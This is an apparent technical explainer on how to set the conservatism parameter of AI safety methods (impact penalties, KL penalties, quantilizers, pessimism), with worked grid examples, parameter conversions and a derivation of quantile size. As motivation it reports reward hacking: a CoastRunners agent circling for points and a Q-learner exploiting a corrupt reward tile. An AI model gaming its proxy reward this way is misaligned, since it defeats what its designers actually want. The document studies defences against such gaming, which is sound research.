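# Choosing how conservative an AI agent should be: impact penalties, KL regularization, quantilization and pessimism

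## Four methods and the parameter each must set

An AI agent's objective leaves things out, whether its designers wrote it or a learning algorithm inferred it from human judgements. A weak agent may still do roughly what its designers hoped for, but a stronger one can find ways to score highly that they would immediately reject. Researchers in AI safety have proposed four families of methods for restraining such an agent: penalties on its side effects, penalties on departing from some ordinary way of behaving, random choice among the better ordinary actions, and planning for the worst plausible case. Each method requires someone to choose a number, its *conservatism parameter*, that determines how far the agent may go.

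In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, a reinforcement learner (a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward) maximized its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without completing the race (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). The score was the *proxy objective*, the reward that the designers gave the system. The *true objective* was what they wanted, presumably a well-driven race, which the system could not observe. Early in training, performance on both probably improved as the boat learned to steer. *Overoptimization* begins when raising the proxy score further lowers performance on the true objective. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human ratings, gives examples from those models, including repeated text, sudden switches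 of language and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in an extremely wrong answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reduces the problem to a grid of tiles. Goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. On one corrupt tile, the agent observes a reward of 1, but the true reward is 0. An agent using Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, ends up spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile.

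Those rewards keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose an agent picks one tile, and ordinary behaviour would land on the corrupt tile 1% of the time, on a goal tile 9% and on an empty tile 90%. That distribution is the *base policy*, or reference policy, which is the trusted or ordinary behaviour from which a designer measures departures. In practice it might come from human demonstrations or from a language model before reward training. In this example, the base policy earns an average true reward of 0.17, a pure maximizer of the proxy earns 0, and an agent that knew the true rewards would earn 0.9.

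### Impact penalties

The designer subtracts a measure of side effects from the reward, so that the agent maximizes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \text{Impact}(s,a)$$

where *R* is the proxy reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and λ, the *impact weight*, sets how much a unit of impact costs. A larger λ is more conservative.

Most of the difficulty with impact penalties lies in defining "impact". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family. The system should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials. But a measure that counts every change in the world also counts the family moving in, so the system could lower its impact score by finishing the house and keeping the family out.

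Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, counts changes in what the agent *could* achieve:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

∅ is the *baseline action* against which the designer measures impact, in this case doing nothing. The designer also supplies auxiliary reward functions, numbered by *i*, which can be unrelated to the task. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, using 30 by default. *Q*ᵢ(*s*,*a*) is how much of the *i*-th auxiliary reward the agent could collect from then on if it took action *a* and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The numerator adds up how much *a* changes these amounts, in either direction, compared with doing nothing. The denominator cancels the arbitrary units of the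 auxiliary rewards.

With λ at zero, the agent maximizes its reward with no penalty. In one test grid, such an agent takes the direct route to its goal and irreversibly shoves a crate into a corner. With a very large λ it does nothing, because only doing nothing is sure to incur no penalty. For these small grids, the value at which λ becomes too large for the agent to be useful can be calculated from the formula. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which wipes out every auxiliary ability, so the fraction equals exactly 1 and finishing is worth 1 − λ. The agent therefore never finishes when λ is above 1. No comparable calculation shows how small λ can get before the agent causes harm. Turner and colleagues only observed that side effects came back in the crate grid as λ got small.

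### KL regularization

Here the penalty falls on departure from the base policy, whatever the consequences of that departure. The agent's policy π, i.e. the probabilities with which it takes each action, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(a)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The first term is the average proxy reward under π. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and the base policy π₀, measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π more often takes actions that π₀ rarely takes. The *KL coefficient* β sets the penalty per nat, so a larger β is more conservative. A designer can also set a *KL budget*, a fixed limit in nats, and let the agent maximize reward within it. According to Lambert, this kind of KL penalty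 is the most popular form of regularization in training language models from human feedback as of 2026, and the base policy is most often the model already trained to follow instructions.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

The policy π* multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and *Z* rescales the results to sum to one. This policy maximizes the objective, which can be rewritten as β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*.

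As β grows, the exponential factor approaches 1 and the agent imitates the base policy more closely. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the action that scores highest on the proxy among those the base policy could take.

Whether a given β is small depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten to keep the behaviour the same. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) removes this dependence by replacing each answer's reward with its rank among answers from the base policy. With these ranks as rewards, only the top 23% of the base policy's answers become more likely at β = 0.1, the top 5% at β = 0.01, and the top 1% at β = 0.001.

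The KL penalty is fairly small for actions that were very rare under the base policy. If an action has a base probability of one in a million and the new policy chooses it 1% of the time, that action adds about 0.09 nats. Some designers instead penalize the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages (π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) − 1)² over the base policy and rises by about 100 for the same change.

### Quantilization

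MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. An agent ranks the base policy's actions by the proxy, discards all but the top fraction *q*, and draws at random from what remains:

$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

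An action that straddles the cutoff receives the remaining probability. The *quantile size* *q* is the conservatism parameter, and a larger *q* again makes the agent more conservative. At *q* = 1, no actions are excluded and the agent imitates the base policy. As *q* approaches zero, the agent takes the highest-scoring action that the base policy could have produced.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base policy. Taylor's guarantees for quantilizers depend on this limit, called the *density-ratio cap*. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. If the base policy rarely takes such an action, a quantilizer will rarely take it either, however well the action scores.

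Instead of drawing an action at random, an agent could add a bonus for ordinary behaviour to each action's score and take the action with the highest total. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such an agent still puts all its probability on one action, so its losses can be unlimited if the proxy is badly wrong about that action.

### Pessimism

A pessimistic agent considers several accounts of how the world works, or of what the true reward is, and picks the policy whose worst result across them is best:

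$$\max_\pi \min_{m\in\mathcal{M}} V_m(\pi)$$

The value *V*ₘ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π if model *m* is correct. The *ambiguity set* 𝓜 contains the models or reward functions that the agent treats as possible. The *pessimism level* determines how much of the uncertainty this set must cover.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) expresses that level as a share of posterior probability, the probability the agent assigns to each model after seeing the evidence. The agent ranks its world-models from most to least probable and admits them in that order until their total probability exceeds the chosen share. A 95% pessimistic agent therefore plans for the worst among models that hold 95% of its belief. (Cohen and Hutter call this share β, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Other methods use a failure probability δ, where a smaller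 value is more conservative, or a multiplier on the width of a confidence interval, where a larger value is more conservative.

Suppose the agent on the grid assigns 60% probability to the hypothesis that all tiles are worth what they show, 30% to only the corrupt tile being worthless, and 10% to the corrupt tile and the goal tiles all being worthless. At a level of 50%, the agent considers only the first hypothesis and goes to the corrupt tile. At 80%, it also considers the second and goes to a goal tile, which has the best worst case. At 95%, it considers all three and goes to an empty tile.

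With a very low level of pessimism, the agent optimizes as usual under its most probable model, while a very high level keeps it in familiar situations. To soften this restriction, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, which can be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than the agent's own worst case. They also cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which the most extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

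### What a principled setting could mean

The formulas give these averages on the one-shot grid. Impact penalties are missing because the grid does not define how each tile affects the agent's other options.

| Method | Setting | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | – | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| KL penalty | β = 1 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
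| KL penalty | β = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Quantilizer | *q* = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Quantilizer | *q* = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pessimism | 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pessimism | 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pessimism | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

It is easy to pick a good setting from the last column, but the designer of a real agent usually has only the column before it, where the loosest setting of every method looks best. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same problem in medicine and finance, where a system that never acts on its predictions is safe but useless, and one that exploits them aggressively will do badly a significant share of the time. Loosening the setting cautiously does not reliably give warning of failure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that a proxy can track the true objective well under weak optimization and then break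 down sharply under strong optimization. They describe the quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned, until a failure that may be sudden.

Designers who call a setting principled may mean quite different things. The strongest claim is that the setting is *derived*, meaning that a theorem gives the parameter as a function of quantities the designer knows beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant give a simple example. If the proxy overestimates the true reward by at most *c* on average under the base policy, and the designer can tolerate an average overestimate of *r*, then *q* should be *c*/*r*. On the grid, the overestimate is 1 on a tile that the base policy hits 1% of the time, so *c* is 0.01, and a tolerance of 0.1 gives *q* = 0.1. The calculation works because the example specifies the true rewards. If the designer has to guess *c*, the resulting *q* is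 also a guess, and Demski and Garrabrant themselves ask how anyone would estimate *c* in practice or where a trustworthy base policy would come from.

The designer chooses a *fitted* setting from measured outcomes. They run the agent at several settings or use records of past behaviour, and measure the true objective or a stand-in that people trust more than the proxy. They then pick the setting by a rule stated in advance. Someone must be able to make these measurements, and the chosen setting is specific to the conditions under which they were made. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a quantilizing agent earned far more true reward than Q-learning did, but its best setting changed with the number of goal tiles on the grid (one, two or four).

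Finally, a designer may choose the setting *by trial*, adjusting it until the behaviour looks right. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how badly the designer thinks the reward might be misspecified, which doesn't determine a specific value. In practice, they suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively. Starting with a high λ reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too reckless, but the designer stops when the agent begins to do its job, and it can still cause side effects at that λ.

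## Translating one parameter into another

Designers can sometimes convert a setting for one method into a setting for another, or at least work out what it permits. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that users care about a level of risk, but most algorithms require a divergence limit or a penalty weight, so users have to learn by trial and error how one relates to the other. They can calculate part of this relationship instead, although several of the conversions work in only one direction.

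### Density ratios and divergences

Most of the conversions go through the density ratio ρ(*a*) = π(*a*)/π₀(*a*), i.e. how many times more likely the new policy makes an action than the base policy did. Both divergences are averages of it over the new policy's actions:

$$\text{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\ln\rho(a)],\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\rho(a)]-1$$

The second expression is the chi-squared divergence in another form, since averaging (ρ − 1)² over the base policy gives the same number.

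For a quantilizer, ρ equals the cap, 1/*q*, on every action it can take. Its KL divergence is therefore ln(1/*q*), and its chi-squared divergence is 1/*q* − 1. On the grid, *q* = 0.1 gives a cap of 10, a KL divergence of 2.30 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9. If one action straddles the cutoff, its ratio is below 1/*q* and both divergences are a little smaller.

If a policy's density ratio never exceeds *C*, its KL divergence is at most ln *C* and its chi-squared divergence is at most *C* − 1, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. A limit on chi-squared also limits KL, since KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) follows from the fact that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. These conversions don't work in reverse, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and still make a very rare action 10,000 times as likely.

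The cap is the easiest of the three numbers to interpret. If an event has probability *p* under the base policy, a policy with cap *C* produces it with probability at most *Cp*. A designer who knows *p* and can tolerate a probability of *t* can therefore set the cap to *t*/*p*. A quantilizer with *q* = *p*/*t* has this cap and earns the highest average proxy reward possible under it.

If *p* is exactly zero, both a cap and any finite KL budget keep it at zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation distance, which measures how much probability two policies assign differently. A limit on total variation lets the agent shift some probability to actions the base policy would never take.

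### Best-of-*n* sampling

In best-of-*n* sampling, a system draws *n* answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. With *n* = 1 the system imitates the base policy, and it becomes less conservative as *n* increases. Developers use the method on language models because it requires no further training.

Let *u* be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. When no answers tie, the density ratio for that answer is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, the reweighting that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study which behaviours become more common under selection. The ratio is highest for the best answer, where it equals *n*, so best-of-*n* has a density-ratio cap of *n*. Averaging its logarithm gives

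$$\text{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

and the corresponding chi-squared divergence is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1).

Many papers have used the KL formula as if it were always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most choose the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. They proved that the formula is an upper bound and that it is close to the true value when repeated samples are unlikely, which they define as *n*² times the probability of the most likely output being much less than 1. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact when different answers always receive different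 rewards and the distribution of rewards under the base policy is continuous and strictly increasing, which requires infinitely many possible answers.

The formula overestimates the KL divergence on the grid because the grid has only three reward levels. Best-of-10 lands on the corrupt tile 9.6% of the time, on a goal tile 55.6% and on an empty tile 34.9%. Its KL divergence is 0.90 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. For cases like this, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base policy's probability for the returned answer. It gives a lower value than the formula when that answer was likely enough to appear repeatedly among the *n* samples.

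### From a KL coefficient to a budget or a cap

Mroueh describes the best policy under a KL budget as the exponential-form solution to the KL-penalized problem, with the coefficient β chosen so that the divergence equals the budget. This coefficient is the budget's Lagrange multiplier, so it gives the rate at which a small increase in the budget raises the average proxy reward. If β = 0.15, adding 0.01 nats to the budget would raise the average proxy reward by about 0.0015.

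The KL budget that matches a given β depends on the reward. On the grid, β = 0.15 corresponds to 2.08 nats. If the faulty sensor on the corrupt tile showed 2 instead of 1, an agent with the same β would use 4.55 nats and go to that tile 99% of the time. With a fixed budget of 2.08 nats, it could go there at most 60% of the time. Developers often combine the two controls by adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes.

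Without knowing the whole reward function, a designer can still get an upper limit from its range. Write Δ for the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The density ratio of the KL-penalized optimum is *e*^(*R*(*a*)/β)/*Z*, and *Z* is an average of such exponentials, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. Dividing the largest exponential by the smallest gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\le e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

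Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, gives the bound KL ≤ Δ²/(8β²). *PoEM* (2026) uses the lemma to compare two policies when one is an exponential reweighting of the other. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the cap is 148 and the optimum's KL is at most 3.1 nats.

With most reward functions, the density ratio stays well below that cap on common actions, and with one kind of reward it stays far below the cap on every action. If the reward is an answer's rank among the base policy's answers, spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, then *Z* is large and the highest density ratio is only about 1/β for small β. At β = 0.2 that is about 5, compared with a general limit of 148. A rare answer with the top rank scores barely higher than the many answers just below it, so it cannot receive most of the probability.

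With these rank rewards and a small β, the KL-penalized optimum has a KL divergence of roughly ln(1/β) − 1 nats, about the same as best-of-*n* with *n* = 1/β. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found a closer match by making the number of samples random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws one sample plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones. When proxy rewards are uniform, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the KL-penalized optimum with the same average reward. It also needs about 1/β samples on average. A developer could use it to try several KL coefficients without retraining the model for each one.

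The cap also depends on which penalty is used. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared term to the KL term and multiplies both by the same coefficient, β. (Its chi-squared divergence is half the one defined here.) The cap is then at most 1 + Δ/β, so it grows linearly with 1/β instead of exponentially. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, it falls from 148 to 6. Copying a coefficient from one penalty to the other would therefore change the agent's behaviour considerably.

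### A KL penalty as a worst case

The KL penalty looks quite different from pessimism, since it contains no set of possible reward functions. But Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL-penalized agent behaves exactly as if it were planning for the worst reward function in a certain set. Imagine an adversary who subtracts an amount *d*(*a*) from the reward of each action, where *d*(*a*) may be negative. Then

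$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\min_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R-d]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{d(a)/\beta}\le 1$$

(Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient used here.)

To see why, define ν(*a*) = π₀(*a*)*e*^(*d*(*a*)/β). The constraint requires the values of ν to sum to at most one, and for any such ν the average of ln(π/ν) under π cannot be negative. This average equals KL(π‖π₀) − 𝔼[*d*]/β, so the adversary can lower the agent's average reward by at most β KL(π‖π₀). It achieves this maximum by choosing ν = π, which means subtracting β ln(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) from each action's reward. The subtraction is large where the agent has greatly increased an action's probability relative to π₀ and negative where it has reduced it.

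The allowed subtractions do not depend on the agent's policy, so maximizing the KL-penalized reward is equivalent to solving a pessimistic agent's max–min problem. The ambiguity set contains every reward function *R* − *d* that satisfies the constraint, and a larger β enlarges it. For a single action with base probability *p*, the adversary can subtract at most β ln(1/*p*), so the agent allows for the largest overestimates of reward on actions that the base policy rarely takes.

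With β = 0.15 on the grid, the adversary changes every tile's reward to 0.574, lowering the corrupt tile from 1 and the goal tiles from 0.9, and raising the empty tiles from 0.1. Brekelmans and colleagues call this an indifference condition, because the agent then has no reason to prefer one tile to another. The agent's KL-penalized reward is also 0.574, which is a guaranteed minimum for every reward function in the set.

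The true reward on the grid is not in the set for any β, because the constraint forces the adversary to raise some rewards whenever it lowers others, while the proxy on the grid only overestimates. The designer can still get a guarantee by subtracting a further β ln 𝔼[*e*^(error/β)], where the average is over the base policy and the error is the overestimate on each tile. This term is 0.33, which leaves a guaranteed true reward of 0.25. The agent actually earns 0.72. So a KL coefficient does correspond to a pessimism level, but the base policy determines the shape of the ambiguity set, and that shape may not suit the errors in a particular proxy.

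### A one-in-a-million event

Suppose a disastrous event has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, the proxy mistakenly rewards it more than anything else, and the designer limits KL divergence from the base policy to 5 nats. How likely can the event become?

A quantilizer reaches a KL divergence of 5 nats when *q* = *e*⁻⁵, or 0.0067. It can then multiply the event's probability by at most 148, to no more than 0.015%. Best-of-*n* reaches 5 nats at *n* = 402, where the event's probability is 0.040%.

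The matching chi-squared budget is 148 − 1 = 147, the chi-squared divergence of that same quantilizer. An agent that raises the event's probability from *p* to *x* as cheaply as possible scales all other actions down by the same factor, at a cost of

$$\chi^2=\frac{(x-p)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Setting this equal to 147 gives *x* = 0.012, or about 1.2%.

Under a plain KL budget, the cheapest way of reaching *x* again scales everything else down equally, and the cost is

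$$\text{KL}=x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}$$

At *x* = 0.41, the first term is 5.30 and the second is −0.31, for a total of 4.99 nats. The budget therefore allows the event a probability of about 41%. Making the event rarer under the base policy reduces this probability surprisingly little.

| Limit | Highest probability if *p* is one in a million | Highest probability if *p* is one in a billion |
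|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.0067 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| Best-of-402 | 0.040% | 0.000040% |
| Chi-squared budget of 147 | 1.2% | 0.038% |
| KL budget of 5 nats | 41% | 27% |

Knowing only that all four agents stay within 5 nats of the base policy gives no reason to expect such differences. However, the KL figures describe what an agent *could* do within its budget, which it would do only if the proxy made it worthwhile.

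A coefficient can prevent this. If the disastrous event earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, then Δ = 1, and setting β = 0.2 gives a cap of *e*⁵, or 148, as for the quantilizer. The event's probability is again about 0.015%, and the agent uses only 0.0006 nats. To make it use all 5 nats with this reward, the designer would have to lower β to about 0.074. A KL coefficient of 0.2 and a budget of 5 nats therefore restrict the agent very differently here, even though both give the number *e*⁵.

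The same cap limits rare successes as much as rare disasters, and Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered it as an obstacle in *SAGE*. They study language models on long reasoning problems, where only complete solutions earn a reward and the base policy almost never finds one. If solutions have total probability *p* under the base policy and rewards run from 0 to Δ, the KL-penalized optimum can shift at most (*e*^(Δ/β) − 1)*p* of the total probability away from the base policy's behaviour. With β = 0.2, Δ = 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of success, the limit is again about 0.015%.

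The protection from β = 0.2 disappears if the reward has no upper limit. The event becomes as likely as everything else combined once its reward exceeds the others by β ln(1/*p*), or 2.76, which is also the most the imagined adversary could subtract from it. With an advantage of 4, the event's probability is 99.8%. Mroueh observes that reward models for language are typically unbounded because their last layer is a linear function, which can output any number. A designer can clip the rewards to restore a finite Δ. Without clipping, the risk depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when those errors are heavy-tailed.

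### Decisions that take many steps

The caps above apply to a single decision. A language model's entire answer to a prompt can count as one decision, with Δ as the reward range for complete answers. When an agent acts repeatedly in an environment, its density ratios multiply across steps, so a quantilizer that applies *q* separately at each of *T* steps has a cap of 1/*q*ᵀ over the whole sequence.

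*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a small example for KL penalties. An agent repeatedly chooses between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0, the base policy chooses each with equal probability, and the process stops at a random time. At β = 0.2, each choice of the rewarded action multiplies the density ratio of the path by 1.99. After eight such choices the ratio exceeds 148, and it keeps growing until the process stops.

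When the environment itself is random, the same paper proves a bound that holds for any event *E*:

$$P^*(E)\le\left(e^{2.75H/\beta}\,P_0(E)\right)^{1/(1+6H/\beta)}$$

*P** and *P*₀ are the event's probabilities under the KL-penalized optimum and the base policy, and *H* limits how much one random transition can change the agent's expected future reward. For a one-in-a-million event with *H*/β = 5, the right-hand side is 99.8%, which rules out almost nothing. The true probability could be much lower, but a designer cannot simply apply the single-decision cap to a long task.

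### Impact weights

Quantile sizes, KL coefficients and density-ratio caps all restrict how an agent changes the probabilities of actions, whereas an impact weight restricts the actions' effects. Suppose a warehouse robot learned its base policy from workers who shove crates into corners on 90% of their trips. Always shoving them gives a KL divergence from the base policy of only ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. Attainable utility preservation would penalize each shove by the same amount whether the workers did it often or never, because the penalty depends only on what the robot can still achieve afterwards. Now suppose that on one trip in a million, the workers spun once before setting off. Always spinning gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, although a spin has almost no impact because it leaves the robot's abilities almost unchanged.

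Similar probabilities also don't guarantee similar rewards. *BRAC+* (2021), a paper on learning from recorded behaviour, proves that two policies' long-run values can differ by any amount even when the KL divergence between them is small.

No formula can therefore convert λ into β from the two numbers alone. A conversion does exist if the base policy already avoids impact in a particular way, with the probability of an action falling by a factor of *e*^*c* for each additional unit of impact. Substituting that base policy into the exact KL-penalized solution gives

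$$\pi^*(a)\propto \exp\left(\frac{R(a)-\beta c\,\text{Impact}(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The agent then chooses randomly, favouring actions with a high impact-penalized reward, and its effective impact weight is λ = β*c*. The hurried workers do not fit this pattern. To check whether another base policy does, a designer would need to measure the impact of its actions, and could then penalize impact directly.

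### Conversion table

*C* is a density-ratio cap, *D* is a chi-squared budget, *p* is the event's probability under the base policy, and Δ is the range of the proxy reward.

| Setting | Converts to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile size *q* | Cap 1/*q* | Single decision |
| Quantile size *q* | KL = ln(1/*q*); χ² = 1/*q* − 1 | Exact if no action straddles the cutoff; otherwise upper bounds |
| Cap *C* | KL ≤ ln *C*; χ² ≤ *C* − 1; event probability ≤ *Cp* | Any policy within the cap; the divergence limits do not imply the cap |
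| Chi-squared budget *D* | KL ≤ ln(1 + *D*); event probability ≤ *p* + √(*Dp*(1 − *p*)) | Any policy within the budget; a KL limit does not imply a chi-squared limit |
| Best-of-*n* | Cap *n*; KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*; χ² = (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1) | Divergences exact for continuous rewards without ties; otherwise upper bounds |
| KL coefficient β | KL budget equal to KL(π*‖π₀) | Same base policy and same reward; training reaches the optimum |
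| KL coefficient β | Cap *e*^(Δ/β); KL ≤ Δ²/(8β²) | Single decision; finite Δ; training reaches the optimum |
| KL coefficient β | Cap of about 1/β; best-of-*n* with *n* ≈ 1/β | Rewards are ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1; β is small |
| Coefficient β on KL + χ²/2 | Cap 1 + Δ/β | Single decision; finite Δ; training reaches the optimum |
| KL coefficient β | Worst case over rewards *R* − *d* | The average of *e*^(*d*/β) under the base policy is at most 1 |
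| Impact weight λ | KL coefficient λ/*c* | Base probabilities fall by a factor of *e*^*c* per unit of impact; no general conversion |

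## Choosing the quantile size

A designer can derive the quantile size *q* by measuring how highly the proxy scores ordinary behaviour and how much it overestimates that behaviour. The derivation uses two theorems that Jessica Taylor proved when she introduced quantilizers.

### Taylor's two theorems

Call the amount by which an action's proxy reward exceeds its true reward its *hidden cost*, *h*(*a*), and set it to zero if the proxy doesn't overestimate the action. Write *k* for the base policy's average hidden cost, which is the *c* in Demski and Garrabrant's rule. The density-ratio cap of 1/*q* then limits the quantilizer's average hidden cost:

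$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[h]=\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,h(a)=\frac{k}{q}$$

In MIRI's summary, an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base policy, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much.

The proof holds however the hidden cost is distributed, so the designer doesn't need to know which actions are bad. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely safe, even if the picker can't tell which apple is rotten.

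Taylor's other theorem is that no rule achieves more proxy reward with the same worst-case guarantee. For any policy, *C* is the largest factor by which it raises an action's probability above the base policy's. If all the hidden cost lies on that action, the expected cost is *k* under the base policy and *Ck* under the new one, so the worst case depends only on *C*. To get the most proxy reward without exceeding *C*, the designer multiplies the base probability of the highest-scoring action by *C*, then does the same for the next action down, and stops when the probabilities add up to one. This gives a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*C*. A policy that takes actions the base policy never takes has no guarantee, because such an action could have an unlimited hidden cost without affecting *k*.

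### From *k* to *q*

Let *U*(*q*) be the average proxy reward of the top fraction *q* of the base policy's actions. The quantilizer's average true reward is at least

$$G(q)=U(q)-\frac{k}{q}$$

To choose *q*, the designer first estimates *k* by having people evaluate a random sample of ordinary actions more carefully than the proxy does. The designer then scores a large sample of actions with the proxy, sorts them by score to obtain *U*(*q*) for every *q*, and picks the *q* with the highest *G*.

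Suppose the base policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction *q* then averages 1 − *q*/2, so *G*(*q*) = 1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*. Setting the derivative to zero gives *q* = √(2*k*), and the guaranteed value is 1 − √(2*k*). With *k* = 0.005, the best *q* is 0.1, which guarantees an average true reward of 0.90. Imitating the base policy (*q* = 1) guarantees only 0.495.

If *k* is really 0.05, ten times the estimate, the guarantee at *q* = 0.1 falls to 0.45. That is no better than imitation, and the best setting, *q* = 0.32, would have guaranteed 0.68. If *k* is really 0.0005, *q* = 0.1 guarantees 0.945, and the best *q* would have guaranteed 0.968. Underestimating *k* by a factor of ten therefore loses 0.23 of guaranteed reward, while overestimating it by the same factor loses 0.023, so a designer who is unsure should round *k* up.

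There is a shortcut that works for any distribution of scores. At the best *q*, the cutoff score *t* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}[\max(R(a)-t,\,0)]=k$$

and the guaranteed value is *t* itself. To see why, imagine an adversary who may distribute an average hidden cost of *k* over the base policy's actions. The best use of it is to bring every score above *t* down to *t*, which leaves the agent nothing better to find. So a designer can go down the sorted list of scores until the average excess above the cutoff reaches *k*. If the excess is still below *k* at the bottom of the list, the agent should simply imitate. On the grid from the earlier examples, *k* is 0.01 and the equation gives *t* = 0.81. The agent should keep the corrupt and goal tiles, so *q* = 0.1, and its actual average true reward there is also 0.81.

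Best-of-*n* sampling has a cap of *n*, so its average hidden cost is at most *nk*. With evenly spread scores and *k* = 0.005, the best *n* is 13, which guarantees 0.86. That is less than the quantilizer's 0.90, as Taylor's second theorem implies.

### Measuring the proxy's error

When the proxy is a learned model, the designer may already have an estimate of *k*. Suppose people rate answers drawn from the base policy, and the designer trains a reward model on some of the ratings and tests it on the rest. The model's average absolute error on the test answers is an upper estimate of *k*, because it includes underestimates as well as overestimates. With evenly spread scores, an error of 0.02 gives *q* = 0.2 and a guarantee of 0.80. If more training data reduces the error to 0.005, *q* falls to 0.1 and the guarantee rises to 0.90.

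Tying *q* to the measured error in this way lets the agent optimize harder only as its proxy improves. It also gives the designer a reason to reject small reductions in *q*, which would otherwise always be tempting because the harm from each one may be hard to notice. Demski and Garrabrant's rule, which divides *k* by a tolerated cost, instead keeps the limit on hidden cost fixed as the proxy improves.

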